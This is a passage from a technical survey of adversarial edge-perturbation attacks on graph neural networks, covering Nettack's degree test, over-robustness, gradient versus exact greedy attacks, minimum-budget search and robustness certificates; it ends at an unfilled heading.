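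Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same result. (Günnemann is an author of both papers.) They argued that if the limit barely weakens attacks, enforcing it is like adding one more weak defence, and they left it out of their own experiments. They also objected that the degree distribution is an arbitrary choice among the many properties that could distinguish two graphs, and that this property of the whole graph has no clear relationship to the labels, which are local.

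The original argument was that different degree distributions make tampering obvious. That is a reason to reject graphs that fail the test, but it doesn't show that graphs that pass look normal. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. An attacker can take an edge between two theory papers and another between two neural-network papers, and swap their endpoints so that both edges cross topics but all four papers keep their degrees. Repeating this can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one while Λ stays at zero.

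*Blackknife* (2026), an attack on graphs with several types of link, similarly adds a link of the same type for every link it deletes, so each target keeps its degree while its neighbours change.

The power-law assumption is also questionable. Gosch and colleagues note that not all real graphs satisfy it, and *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) reached the conclusion in its title after comparing power-law fits with those of other distributions.

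Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker can get around such measures in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked Cora with a gradient method, generated four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed, and kept those that raised the chosen measure least. Across four measures, including Nettack's degree statistic, the scores fell by 64% to 100%. No attack lost more than two percentage points of its effect, and those tuned to the degree statistic became slightly more damaging.

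A tuned attack also had to add more than 10% extra edges before any of the four measures flagged it as significant. Jo and colleagues tested significance at the conventional p-value of 0.05, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to Nettack's much lower threshold.

A defender who looks at individual edges does much better. Jo and colleagues scored every edge with several methods and measured how often an original edge ranked as more genuine than an added one, where guessing gives 0.5. Against Metattack on Cora, with 10% of edges attacked, a model based on degrees scored 0.549, comparing the words of the two linked papers scored 0.840, and a detector trained on the attacked graph itself scored 0.894. These attacks change hundreds of edges, so the results are weak evidence of how well a defender could spot five edges at one node. They do suggest that a competent defender would have little reason to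 rely on the degree check that Nettack is designed to pass.

### Should the changed node keep its old label?

Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that noticeability is usually a proxy for whether the node's correct label has stayed the same. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a node's links are part of the evidence for its class. If an attack leaves most of a paper's citations pointing to neural-network papers, "neural networks" may be the best available label.

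Gosch and colleagues make this precise by comparing the tested model with a reference classifier whose predictions are treated as correct. The two must agree on the clean graph. A change is then adversarial only if it flips the tested model's prediction but not the reference's. If it flips only the reference's prediction, they call the tested model over-robust, because its prediction should have changed too.

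Real datasets lack such a reference, so they generated graphs from a random process, the contextual stochastic block model. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes link with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% otherwise, which gives about the same numbers of same-class and other-class neighbours as in Cora. The features of the two classes follow bell curves whose centres lie K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative. Because the process is known, one can compute the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable class, so no other classifier can beat it on average.

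In this model, each added link to the other class, or removed link to the same class, divides the odds of the old class by about 4.2. Suppose a node has uninformative features, three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. The odds then favour its class by about 18 to 1. Two changes bring the odds to about even, and a third makes the other class more likely. Nettack's budget for this node would allow six changes.

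Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to other-class nodes with similar features and counted how often the Bayes classifier's answer changed:

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes accuracy, features only | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% |
| Bayes accuracy, features and links | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Answer changed by 1 added edge | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| By 2 added edges | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% |
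| By as many edges as the node's degree | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% |
| By the degree plus two | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% |

When Nettack chooses the edges, the values in the last row are 90.1%, 79.6% and 50.2%. So on these graphs, an attack that uses Nettack's standard budget often changes the correct label. A victim that then changes its prediction may be right to do so.

The attacks still expose real errors, because networks often fail before the correct label changes. With the degree as the budget and K = 1, Gosch and colleagues found that only 6.0% of a GCN's measured robustness to Nettack lay beyond the point where the Bayes answer changed. Most of the changes the GCN withstood were therefore ones it should have withstood, and many of its failures came while the old label was still right. For a network that ignores links, and so never yields to an edge attack, the figure was 28.4%. Perfect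 robustness within that budget would therefore be a flaw. Accounting for label changes had little effect on their rankings of models under strong attacks, but could change rankings under weak attacks a lot.

The degree test doesn't help here. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without it on synthetic graphs that do follow a power law, and measured almost the same over-robustness both times. This supports the objection that the degree distribution has little to do with labels. Spreading the known training labels along the links after the GCN had made its predictions did help. At K = 1, this cut the GCN's over-robustness to Nettack from 6.0% to 2.0% and raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 87.6%.

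The evidence from real graphs is more indirect. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked test papers to similar papers from one other class. The median paper that began with one link kept its predicted label through more than ten added links. They suspect over-robustness in the most resistant quarter of papers, but can't confirm it without a reference classifier.

It can also be unclear which label is correct after an attack. In the synthetic model, each node gets its class before it gets any links, so an attacker's edges don't change that class. They change the best guess of someone who assumes every link is genuine. A fraudster who buys followers is still a fraudster, so the operator of a fraud detector wants the label to stay the same however many links the fraudster adds. But if someone hijacks an honest account and uses it to contact other fraudsters, the operator wants the label to change,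 even though the altered graph could look the same as in the first case.

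## When exact greedy search beats gradient methods

Nettack scores a candidate edge by computing the loss after flipping it. Most other attacks estimate that loss from a gradient, which takes much less computation but can misrank the candidates. For a single target node, greedy search with exact scores usually needs no more flips than a gradient attack, and sometimes fewer. The difference is often small, though, and gradient attacks can handle graphs where testing every candidate would take too long.

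### Treating an edge as a number

A gradient can be computed only for a quantity that varies continuously, but an edge either exists or doesn't. Gradient attacks therefore let each entry of A take any value between 0 and 1. An edge of weight 0.3 then adds 0.3 to the degree of each node it joins and, before normalisation, carries 0.3 times the usual features. The loss becomes a smooth function of the weights, so backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can find the slope with respect to every node pair's weight in a single pass.

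The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), from *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018), uses these slopes directly:

1. Train a GCN and compute the slope of the target's loss for every pair of nodes.
2. Drop the pairs whose slope points the wrong way.
3. Flip the remaining pair with the steepest slope.
4. Recompute the slopes on the changed graph, and repeat until the budget runs out.

*MGA* (2020), which adds momentum to FGA, gives the rule for the second step. If the slope is positive, increasing the pair's weight raises the loss, so FGA adds a link if none exists. If the slope is negative, decreasing the weight raises the loss, so FGA deletes the link if there is one. FGA can't use a missing link with a negative slope, because the link's weight can't go below zero.

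The name FGA covers two attacks. The original recomputes the gradients after every edge flip, and Jin and colleagues describe it the same way. Mujkanovic and colleagues use a single-step version, which computes the gradients once on the clean graph and flips the top-ranked edges all at once.

### Where the slope goes wrong

The ten-node example graph shows how a gradient can mislead. The target v starts with two old-class neighbours, a and b, and its best single flip is a link to the hub h. Suppose the attacker considers the link v–x instead and gives it a weight t. Then s(v) is 3 + t, s(x) is 2 + t, and the weights in the target's score become

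```
P(v,v) = [1/(3+t) + 1 + t²/(2+t)] / (3+t)
P(v,a) = [1/(3+t) + 1/2] / √(2(3+t))          (the same for b)
P(v,x) = [t/(3+t) + t/(2+t)] / √((3+t)(2+t))
P(v,y) = [t/(2+t)] / √(2(3+t))

loss(t) = −P(v,v) − 2P(v,a) + 2P(v,x) + 2P(v,y)
```

At t = 0, the slope of this loss is 1.478. Of that, 0.389 comes from the falling weight on v, a and b, and 1.089 from the rising weight on x and y. The same calculation for v–h gives 0.389 + 0.929, or 1.318. A gradient attack therefore ranks x above h.

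Adding the slope to the clean loss of −1.125 gives the loss that the gradient predicts for a full flip:

| Flip at v | Slope | Predicted loss | True loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add v–x or v–y | 1.478 | +0.353 | −0.354 |
| Add a link to a leaf of h | 1.328 | +0.203 | −0.440 |
| Add v–h | 1.318 | +0.193 | −0.243 |
| Delete v–a or v–b | −0.014 | −1.111 | −1.000 |

The hub is the best of the seven possible additions but has the smallest slope. The gradient also predicts that any one of the seven would flip the label, but none does.

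The slope at t = 0 describes the effect of only the first small fraction of a link. As t increases, so do the degrees in the denominators, and each further increase in t adds less weight. This reduction is greatest for neighbours with few links. For x, s(x) rises from 2 to 3, and the final weight is 0.168, about half the 0.340 predicted from the slope. For h, s(h) rises only from 5 to 6, and the final weight is 0.085, about 62% of the predicted 0.138.

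The gradient at t = 0 also omits the t² term, whose slope there is zero, and this adds to the error. The term comes from the route from v to the new neighbour and back, which strengthens v's own old-class features. With a full link, it adds 1/3 for x and 1/6 for h, before scaling. At t = 0.25, x is still slightly ahead, with a loss of −0.818 against −0.830 for the hub h. By t = 0.5, the hub has overtaken it, with a loss of −0.593 against −0.607 for x.

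The wrong first choice does little harm here. After adding v–x, the original FGA recomputes the slopes as 0.884 for v–h, 0.878 for v–y and 0.871 for a leaf. It then adds v–h, which gives the same two edges as exact greedy search and the same loss of +0.259. The single-step version adds v–x and v–y together, because they tie for the steepest slope on the clean graph. Its loss is only +0.079, but that still flips the label. The error would matter more to an attacker who relied on the predicted +0.353 and stopped after one edge.

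### Averaging the slope

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) identifies inaccurate gradients as the main problem in applying image attacks to graphs, and proposes integrated gradients as a fix. Researchers first developed this technique to explain neural networks' predictions. It averages the gradient at several points between an entry's current value and its flipped value, and the attack then ranks flips by that average.

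On the example graph, the average slope as t goes from 0 to 1 is 0.771 for v–x and 0.882 for v–h. These averages equal the true gains exactly, because the integral of a slope is the total change. The hub therefore ranks first again.

But subtracting the loss before the flip from the loss after it gives the same true gain with less computation. It takes one more run of the model and no gradients. Integrated gradients can save computation only if one path changes many edges together, so that each gradient can be used for all of them. The averages then add up to the effect of changing all those edges, but the average for one edge may not match the effect of changing that edge alone. In timings by Mafi and colleagues, which covered only feature flips, an integrated-gradients attack was hundreds of times slower than Nettack.

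### Nettack against a gradient attack

Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks image classifiers by shifting each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign. They adapted FGSM to keep every entry in the attacked graph 0 or 1. Both attacks were direct and used Nettack's usual budget, and the victim models were retrained afterwards. The random attack in the table adds links to nodes of other classes. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks and ignores node features.

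| Fraction of targets still correct | No attack | Nettack | FGSM | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| CiteSeer, DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Nettack did better in all six cases, and in three more with a third kind of model, Column Networks. On Cora-ML with a GCN, however, the difference is only two percentage points, or about four of the 200 targets. The large gap is on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs, where FGSM did worse than adding links at random. Blogs there have about 27 links on average, compared with about six for papers in Cora-ML, so the budgets are much larger. Zügner and colleagues don't explain why FGSM does so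 badly on this graph.

Their general explanation is that gradients are poorly suited to discrete data. To show this, they plotted the gradient for entries of A against the actual change in loss from flipping them. The two often disagreed, and in some of the plotted examples they had opposite signs, so a flip that looked helpful would have hurt the attack.

In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a GCN on Cora-ML. They sampled pairs of edges that shared a node and measured the loss after flipping each edge alone and both together. For every node they examined, they found cases where the gradient had the wrong sign. They also found pairs where each flip alone moved the loss one way but both together moved it the other way. Because they were looking for such failures, their plots don't show how common these are among the edges an attacker would consider.

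Exact scoring removes only the first problem. Rescoring after every flip accounts for interactions with earlier changes, but not with later ones.

FGSM is also a weak representative of gradient attacks. Some later attacks use gradients to choose a whole set of flips together, and others recompute the gradients after each flip.

### PGD and random blocks

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs. Instead of committing to one edge at a time, PGD spreads the budget over many possible flips and adjusts the shares:

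1. **Relax.** Give every possible flip a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means a full flip. The weights may add up to at most the budget.
2. **Step.** Compute the gradient of the attack loss and move every weight a little in the direction that helps the attack.
3. **Project.** If the new weights break the limits, replace them with the closest set of weights that doesn't. Then go back to the second step.
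4. **Sample.** After the last step, treat each weight as the probability of making that flip. Draw several random sets of flips, discard those over budget, and keep the one that does the most damage.

Xu and colleagues took 200 steps and drew 20 samples in their experiments. For a single target, the attacker can fix the weights of all flips elsewhere in the graph at zero.

The projection subtracts the same number μ from every weight, then raises any negative weight to 0 and lowers any weight above 1 to 1. The algorithm repeatedly halves an interval to find the μ that brings the total down to the budget. If the budget is one flip and a step produces weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the total of 1.8 is too high. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, and raising the last to 0 makes the total 1.

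These weights satisfy the budget only on average. A random draw from them makes only the first flip with probability 0.36, only the second with probability 0.16, neither with probability 0.24, and both, which exceeds the budget, with probability 0.24. PGD therefore draws many samples and checks each one.

PGD can undo an early mistake, because a weight that grows in the first few steps can shrink later. But its best set of fractional weights need not be close to any good set of whole flips. On the example graph with a budget of one, half a link to x and half a link to h give a loss of −0.183, which is higher than the −0.243 from the best whole link, v–h. The gradient therefore moves PGD towards a mixture that the attacker can't use, and the final sampling has to turn it into real edges.

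Xu and colleagues used PGD to lower accuracy across all test nodes. By changing 5% of Cora's edges, it raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack raised it to 25.2%. This isn't evidence against exact scoring, because the greedy attack, a variant of Metattack without retraining, also chose edges by their gradients. The result suggests that gradient attacks on many nodes do better when they can revise earlier choices.

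The number of weights is a problem on large graphs. Cora has 3.7 million pairs of nodes, but OGB-arXiv has about 14.3 billion. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which runs PGD on a random block of pairs. After each step, it keeps the pairs whose weights have grown and replaces the rest with random ones. The extra memory depends on the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), PR-BCD's developers applied it to graphs with up to 100 million nodes.

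PR-BCD skips most of the pairs. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked OGB-arXiv, they used blocks of a million pairs for 200 rounds, then kept the best block fixed for another 50, which covers at most 1.4% of all pairs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* argues that an effective attack doesn't need to test every edge, and on small graphs PR-BCD did about as well as the version that keeps every weight. The block size made more difference on larger graphs. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the steepest slopes in each block and spreads the budget over the rounds. It needs even less memory because its blocks can be smaller than the budget.

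Random blocks matter less for a direct attack on one node, because such an attack can change only one row of A. On OGB-arXiv, that row has 169,342 possible flips, few enough for ordinary PGD to give each flip its own weight.

### Gradients on a small subgraph

The best evidence that a single-node attacker can do without exact scores comes from Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*. Their Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) uses the same kind of linear surrogate as Nettack but looks at only a small part of the graph:

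1. Train the surrogate and find the target's most probable wrong class.
2. Extract the subgraph of nodes within two links of the target.
3. Among the nodes of that wrong class, find those whose links to the target would have the steepest slopes. Keep as many as the budget allows flips, and add them to the subgraph as possible new neighbours.
4. Compute the slope for each existing or possible link in the subgraph and make the best flip.
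5. If the flip adds a node, bring in any of its neighbours that are now within two links of the target. Recompute the slopes and repeat.

SGA also divides the surrogate's class scores by 5 before the softmax, because Li and colleagues found that the surrogate gave its top class a probability so close to 1 that the gradients vanished. In exact arithmetic, the softmax cancels out of SGA's loss, as it does for Nettack, so dividing the scores would shrink every gradient equally and leave their order unchanged. The scaling can therefore help only by avoiding rounding errors.

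Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test nodes per dataset, with each target's degree as its budget, and retrained the victim models afterwards. For comparison they included GradArgmax, which computes the gradient only once. These are the results of direct attacks on GCNs:

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without an attack | 83.5% | 71.6% | 86.5% |
| After GradArgmax | 32.6% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
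| After Nettack | 2.4% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| After SGA | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Seconds per target, Nettack | 1.15 | 0.72 | 39.5 |
| Seconds per target, SGA | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.020 |

SGA did slightly better than Nettack on all three graphs. The two attacks were also close on most of the other victim models, though Nettack did better in a few cases, such as GraphSAGE on CiteSeer, where it left 27.9% of targets correctly classified and SGA left 30.2%. SGA was nearly 2,000 times as fast as Nettack on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. On Reddit, with 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges, SGA took about 12 seconds per target, and Nettack could not complete the attack.

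The comparison slightly favours SGA because Nettack also had to satisfy its degree test, although that test usually weakens an attack only a little. The large budget is a bigger limitation. Both attacks made the GCN misclassify nearly every target when they could change as many edges as the target had, so the accuracies don't show which attack would have needed fewer flips.

The example graph suggests that exact scoring could still have an advantage when the budget is tight. With a budget of two, SGA's shortlist of new neighbours would be x and y, because they have the steepest slopes. This would leave out the hub, and SGA would finish at +0.079 instead of +0.259. If the old class had started with a slightly larger lead, two flips would have been enough for Nettack but not for SGA.

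GradArgmax did much worse than SGA, even though Li and colleagues gave both attacks the same surrogate weights and let GradArgmax add links as well as delete them. One likely reason is that GradArgmax computes the gradient only once. The attacks also use different losses. SGA compares the old class with the most likely other class, while GradArgmax raises the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference matters.

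### Testing every flip on the real model

Nettack's scores are exact for its surrogate, not for the network under attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed that remaining approximation with a method they call greedy brute force:

```
repeat up to Δ times:
    for every possible flip at the target or one of its neighbours:
        make the flip, run the victim model, and record the loss
        if the target is now misclassified:
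            return the changed graph
        undo the flip
    make the flip that gave the highest loss
```

Exact greedy search needs only the model's output for each changed graph, not gradients, a linear formula or access to the weights, so it works on any kind of model. It considers edge flips at both the target and its neighbours. It leaves out some flips further away that could affect the prediction only by changing a node's degree, but Mujkanovic and colleagues doubt that one of these is ever the best choice.

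Exact greedy search takes O(Δnd) runs of the model, where Δ is the budget, n is the number of nodes and d is the target's degree. In a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes, a target with four links has about 12,400 possible flips in the first round. A budget of eight could require 100,000 runs or more, although the attack stops as soon as one flip succeeds. Nettack scores about 2,500 edges per round in a direct attack, and each score takes much less computation than a run of the model.

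Mujkanovic and colleagues compared brute force with Nettack, PGD and single-step FGA on Cora-ML and CiteSeer. For each of five random splits, they chose 120 target nodes, 20 from each of six groups with degrees of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8–10 and 15–25. The budgets went up to twice the target's degree. They attacked an ordinary GCN and seven models with defences, adapting the attacks to the defences where necessary. They ran every attack on a trained model first, then reused the changed graphs to poison a newly trained one.

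Greedy brute force needed the fewest flips on more targets than any other attack, though on most targets several attacks tied for the lowest number. PGD came close to brute force overall and, like Nettack, beat it on some of the defended models. FGA was weaker. Brute force was too slow to run on one of the defences, Soft-Median-GDC, so the comparison on that model excludes it.

The ties make sense if many nodes need only one or two flips. With a budget of one, brute force finds any successful flip on its list, and another attack can at best match it. Brute force can do better only on targets where the other attacks pick a wrong edge and need an extra flip as a result.

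PGD and Nettack beat brute force more often under poisoning. One likely reason is that brute force returns the first change that works, even if the target is only just misclassified. Retraining changes the model's weights slightly, which may be enough to restore the old label. Nettack uses its whole budget, so it tends to get the target misclassified by a wider margin.

### Choices that greedy search can't take back

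Once greedy search adds an edge, it never removes that edge to try a different combination. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a single run with a large budget therefore also provides an attack for every smaller budget, because the attacker can stop early. But because the search never revisits its choices, exact scores for single flips don't guarantee the best set of flips.

A four-node graph shows this. Its only links join the target v to a and b, so the fourth node, p, is isolated. The new-class score minus the old-class score is +0.3 for v and p and −1 for a and b. The target's own features therefore favour the new class, but its neighbours keep it in the old one, and the surrogate loss is −0.547.

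Deleting either neighbour raises the loss to −0.350, and adding v–p raises it to −0.320, so greedy search adds v–p. Its best second flip is to delete a neighbour, which brings the loss to −0.105 and leaves the label unchanged. It has to delete the other neighbour as well before the label flips. An attacker who deleted a and b at the start would have needed only two flips and reached +0.300. (Some software would forbid this because it leaves the target without links.)

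Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that a greedy approach can find the best solution for budgets of up to two edges. This is true for a budget of one, where greedy search tests every option, but the four-node graph is a counterexample for a budget of two.

Their own attack, EvA, searches over whole sets of flips without using gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selecting and recombining the better ones. Each candidate is a list of edges to flip, and one generation works like this:

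1. Apply each list to the graph, run the model, and score the damage.
2. Choose parents by drawing small random groups of lists and taking the best from each.
3. Combine two parents by joining part of one list to part of the other.
4. Replace a few edges in the new lists at random, using only edges that touch a node under attack.

This lets EvA keep two flips that work well together even if neither looks promising alone. It needs many runs of the model, but it can test several candidates at once by stacking their graphs into one large graph.

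EvA's headline result is for attacks on many nodes at once, not on single nodes. In the published version of *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) report that it lowers accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best previous attack. In the 2025 version, Akhondzadeh and colleagues allowed changes equal to 10% of the edges around the attacked nodes in Cora-ML, and a GCN's accuracy fell to 42.0% under EvA and 58.5% under PR-BCD.

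Part of that success depends on having many targets. EvA can use accuracy as the score, while a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute. In a test on Cora-ML with a 5% budget, an earlier genetic attack that used cross-entropy left accuracy at 78.9%. Changing only the score to accuracy lowered this to 54.0%, and the improved random replacements then lowered it to 53.0%. With one target, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so every failed attempt gets the same score and the search has no way to rank them. For single nodes, EvA therefore uses a smooth function of the classification margin.

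Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this version against PR-BCD on individual nodes, with budgets from one to ten edges. EvA did better than PR-BCD at every budget except one edge. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed to change the prediction for 16 nodes within ten edges, while EvA failed for only two.

The result for one edge reflects how EvA and PR-BCD search more than the problem itself, since both sample from the possible flips and can miss the right one. Testing every flip at the target would take about 2,500 runs of the model and couldn't miss it. With two or more edges, the results support searching over combinations instead of following gradients. They don't show that EvA needs fewer flips than greedy brute force, because the single-node test compared EvA only with PR-BCD.

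## Finding the smallest number of changes

To turn Nettack into a minimum-budget attack, the attacker checks the target's label after every flip and stops as soon as it changes:

```
flips = 0
while the target keeps its old label and flips < cap:
    make the flip that gives the highest loss
    flips = flips + 1
return flips
```

One greedy run contains the attack for every smaller budget, so the attacker never has to start again. The cap on edge changes, which Zhang and colleagues set at 1,000, matters only for targets that never change label.

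The number of flips a greedy attack uses to change a prediction is generally only an upper bound on the minimum. But if exact greedy search over edges succeeds within two flips, that number is the true minimum for the model it scores. The first round tests every allowed single flip, so if none changes the label, the minimum is at least two. If a second flip then changes the label, the minimum is exactly two. A gradient attack doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't test every flip.

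When greedy search needs three or more flips, proving that no smaller attack exists takes far more evaluations than the search itself. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes in Nettack's experiments, so a target node has 2,809 possible edges, and three greedy rounds take about 8,400 evaluations. If greedy search needs three flips, ruling out a two-flip attack requires checking 3.9 million pairs, which may be manageable on a fast surrogate. If it needs four, there are about 3.7 billion sets of three to check.

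### How greedy search overshoots

In the four-node example graph, greedy search used three flips when two deletions would have been enough. It can also use more flips than necessary when the attacker only adds edges, because the loss always depends on whichever wrong class is currently closest.

Suppose a classifier scores a paper 1.0 higher for theory than for neural networks, and 1.6 higher for theory than for probabilistic methods. An attacker can link the paper to two neural-network papers, which cut theory's lead over neural networks by 0.7 and 0.2, or to two papers on probabilistic methods, which each cut theory's lead over probabilistic methods by 0.9. For simplicity, assume that the effects add up.

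| Edges added | Lead over neural networks | Lead over probabilistic methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Best neural-network paper | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Both neural-network papers | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| One probabilistic-methods paper | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Both probabilistic-methods papers | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Greedy search first adds an edge to the better of the two neural-network papers, because this leaves a lead of 0.3 rather than 0.7. It then adds an edge to the other neural-network paper, but the label still doesn't change. The best pair of edges connects to the two papers on probabilistic methods, so it doesn't include the best first edge.

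With real predictions, it can be just as unclear which class an attack should aim for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Cora node whose own class has a probability of 0.857. The six other classes have probabilities of 0.055, 0.036, 0.022, 0.013, 0.013 and 0.004, so the most likely of them is only 0.019 ahead of the next.

One remedy is to run greedy search once for each wrong class and keep the result with the fewest changes. This would find the right pair here, but it would take six runs per target on Cora. It wouldn't help with the four-node graph, which has only one wrong class.

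### MiBTack

Zhang and colleagues designed MiBTack, short for minimum-budget topology attack, to avoid both problems. It runs PGD on the edges at the target, using the victim model's own gradients, and changes the budget as it goes:

1. **Choose a direction.** Set the budget to one edge. For each wrong class, try a one-edge attack towards that class, and start from the one that makes the most progress.
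2. **Step.** As in ordinary PGD, move the weights of the possible edge flips in the direction that lowers the classification margin.
3. **Project.** If the budget is Δ, subtract the (Δ + 1)-th largest weight from all the weights, then raise negative ones to 0 and lower any above 1 to 1. At most Δ weights remain above zero.
4. **Test.** Round those weights up to full flips and run the model on the changed graph.
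5. **Adjust.** If the label has changed, save the attack if it is the smallest so far, and cut the budget by one edge or by 10%, whichever is more. If the label hasn't changed, raise the budget by the same rule. Return to step 2.
6. **Stop.** After the first success, continue for up to 800 more rounds with shrinking step sizes, or until a one-edge attack turns up.

MiBTack's projection differs from the one in ordinary PGD, which limits the sum of the weights. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and a budget of one, ordinary PGD kept two partial flips. MiBTack subtracts 0.7 from every weight and keeps only the first flip, whose weight falls to 0.2. Each round therefore produces a set of whole edges that the attacker could flip.

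Because the budget keeps rising and falling, the search repeatedly crosses the point where the label changes. Each time, it can drop an edge that looked useful earlier. PGD can still miss a good set of edges, so the number of changes MiBTack finds is also only an upper bound on the smallest number needed.

#### How many edges it saves

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes in each of four graphs, with three kinds of model. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear step, much like Nettack's surrogate. APPNP computes class scores from each node's own features and then spreads them over the graph, so it depends less on the links. The models' weights stayed fixed during the attack. The researchers also ran Nettack and FGA for comparison, using the stopping rule above.

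This table gives the total number of edge changes. The first number in each cell is the lower of Nettack's and FGA's totals, and the second is MiBTack's.

| | GCN | SGC | APPNP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 357 / 330 | 437 / 385 | 679 / 507 |
| CiteSeer | 438 / 444 | 411 / 386 | 494 / 412 |
| PubMed | 354 / 348 | 359 / 364 | 514 / 527 |
| PolBlogs | 2,011 / 1,961 | 3,518 / 3,328 | 5,619 / 5,494 |

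MiBTack used the fewest edges in nine of the twelve cases. Nettack used fewer on CiteSeer with a GCN and on PubMed with SGC and APPNP. In those three cases, MiBTack must have missed the minimum for at least some targets.

Across all twelve cases, MiBTack needed only about one fewer edge change than Nettack for every four targets, and on Cora with a GCN only about one fewer for every nine. Some of this difference may come from MiBTack's use of the victim's gradients, since Nettack chose its edges on a linear surrogate and used the victim only to check when to stop.

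The number of edges an attack needs depends heavily on how it chooses them. On Cora with a GCN, an attack that cut links within the target's class and added random links to other classes used 4,057 edges. When it added links only to the most likely wrong class, it used 1,171. Nettack, which also chooses the best node to link to, used 357.

Zhang and colleagues say the improvement is largest on PolBlogs, and suggest that greedy errors accumulate when a target needs many flips. The absolute numbers only partly fit this. MiBTack's largest saving, 190 edges, is on PolBlogs with SGC, but its next largest, 172 edges, is on Cora with APPNP. In relative terms, it saved 25% on Cora with APPNP and only 2% to 5% on PolBlogs.

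The choice of direction seems to explain much of MiBTack's advantage on GCNs. When Zhang and colleagues removed that step, MiBTack's total on Cora rose from 330 to 364, more than Nettack's 357. On CiteSeer it rose from 444 to 459, and on PubMed from 348 to 353, one edge below Nettack. On PolBlogs, which has two classes and so only one possible direction, the total hardly changed (1,961 against 1,967). A greedy attack that tried each wrong class in turn might therefore close much of the gap on the citation networks.

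### Proving that no smaller attack exists

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) emphasise in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* that a failed attack doesn't prove that a node is safe. Establishing a lower bound on the minimum budget requires a robustness certificate, a proof that no allowed set of changes within some budget can flip the label. If a certificate rules out every attack with up to k changes and an attack succeeds with k + 1, the minimum is exactly k + 1.

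Certification methods compute the lowest margin that any allowed graph could produce, or a lower bound on it. If the result is positive, no attack within the budget can flip the prediction.

#### Certificates from random walks

The first certificate for changes to a graph's edges came from Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*. It doesn't apply to ordinary GCNs. It needs a model that first scores every node from its own features and then averages those scores with weights from a random walk:

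margin = Σᵤ π(v, u) × [H(u, c₀) − H(u, c)]

H(u, c) is the score for class c computed from node u's own features. The weight π(v, u) is the share of time a walker starting at the target v spends at node u. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to v.

The attacker wants to steer the walker towards nodes that favour the wrong class c. If every node has its own budget and there is no limit on the total, the choices at different nodes don't compete, and an efficient algorithm finds the best attack exactly:

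1. Compute how much a walker would gain for class c, on average, from each node onwards.
2. At each node, flip the links that improve this the most, up to that node's budget.
3. Recompute the gains on the new graph and choose all the flips again, until they stop changing.

The algorithm chooses edge flips greedily in each round, but unlike Nettack it can undo earlier flips, and Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that it reaches the optimum. The calculation took a few seconds with 10,000 changeable edges.

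A limit on the total number of flips makes the problem NP-hard, because each flip at one node leaves fewer for the others. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently, so Bojchevski and Günnemann count the flips more loosely, in a way that allows the attacker at least as much as the real limit does. The problem then becomes a linear program, which is easy to solve, and its answer can't be higher than the true worst margin. A positive answer therefore proves that the node is safe, but a negative answer doesn't show whether it is.

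If the attacker can change only the target's outgoing links in a directed graph, the target's own budget is also the total budget. For this type of model, one could then find the exact minimum by running the algorithm with a budget of one, then two, and so on until the prediction flips. This doesn't work for undirected graphs, where each new link also gives the walker a new way back from the neighbour.

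#### Exact verification

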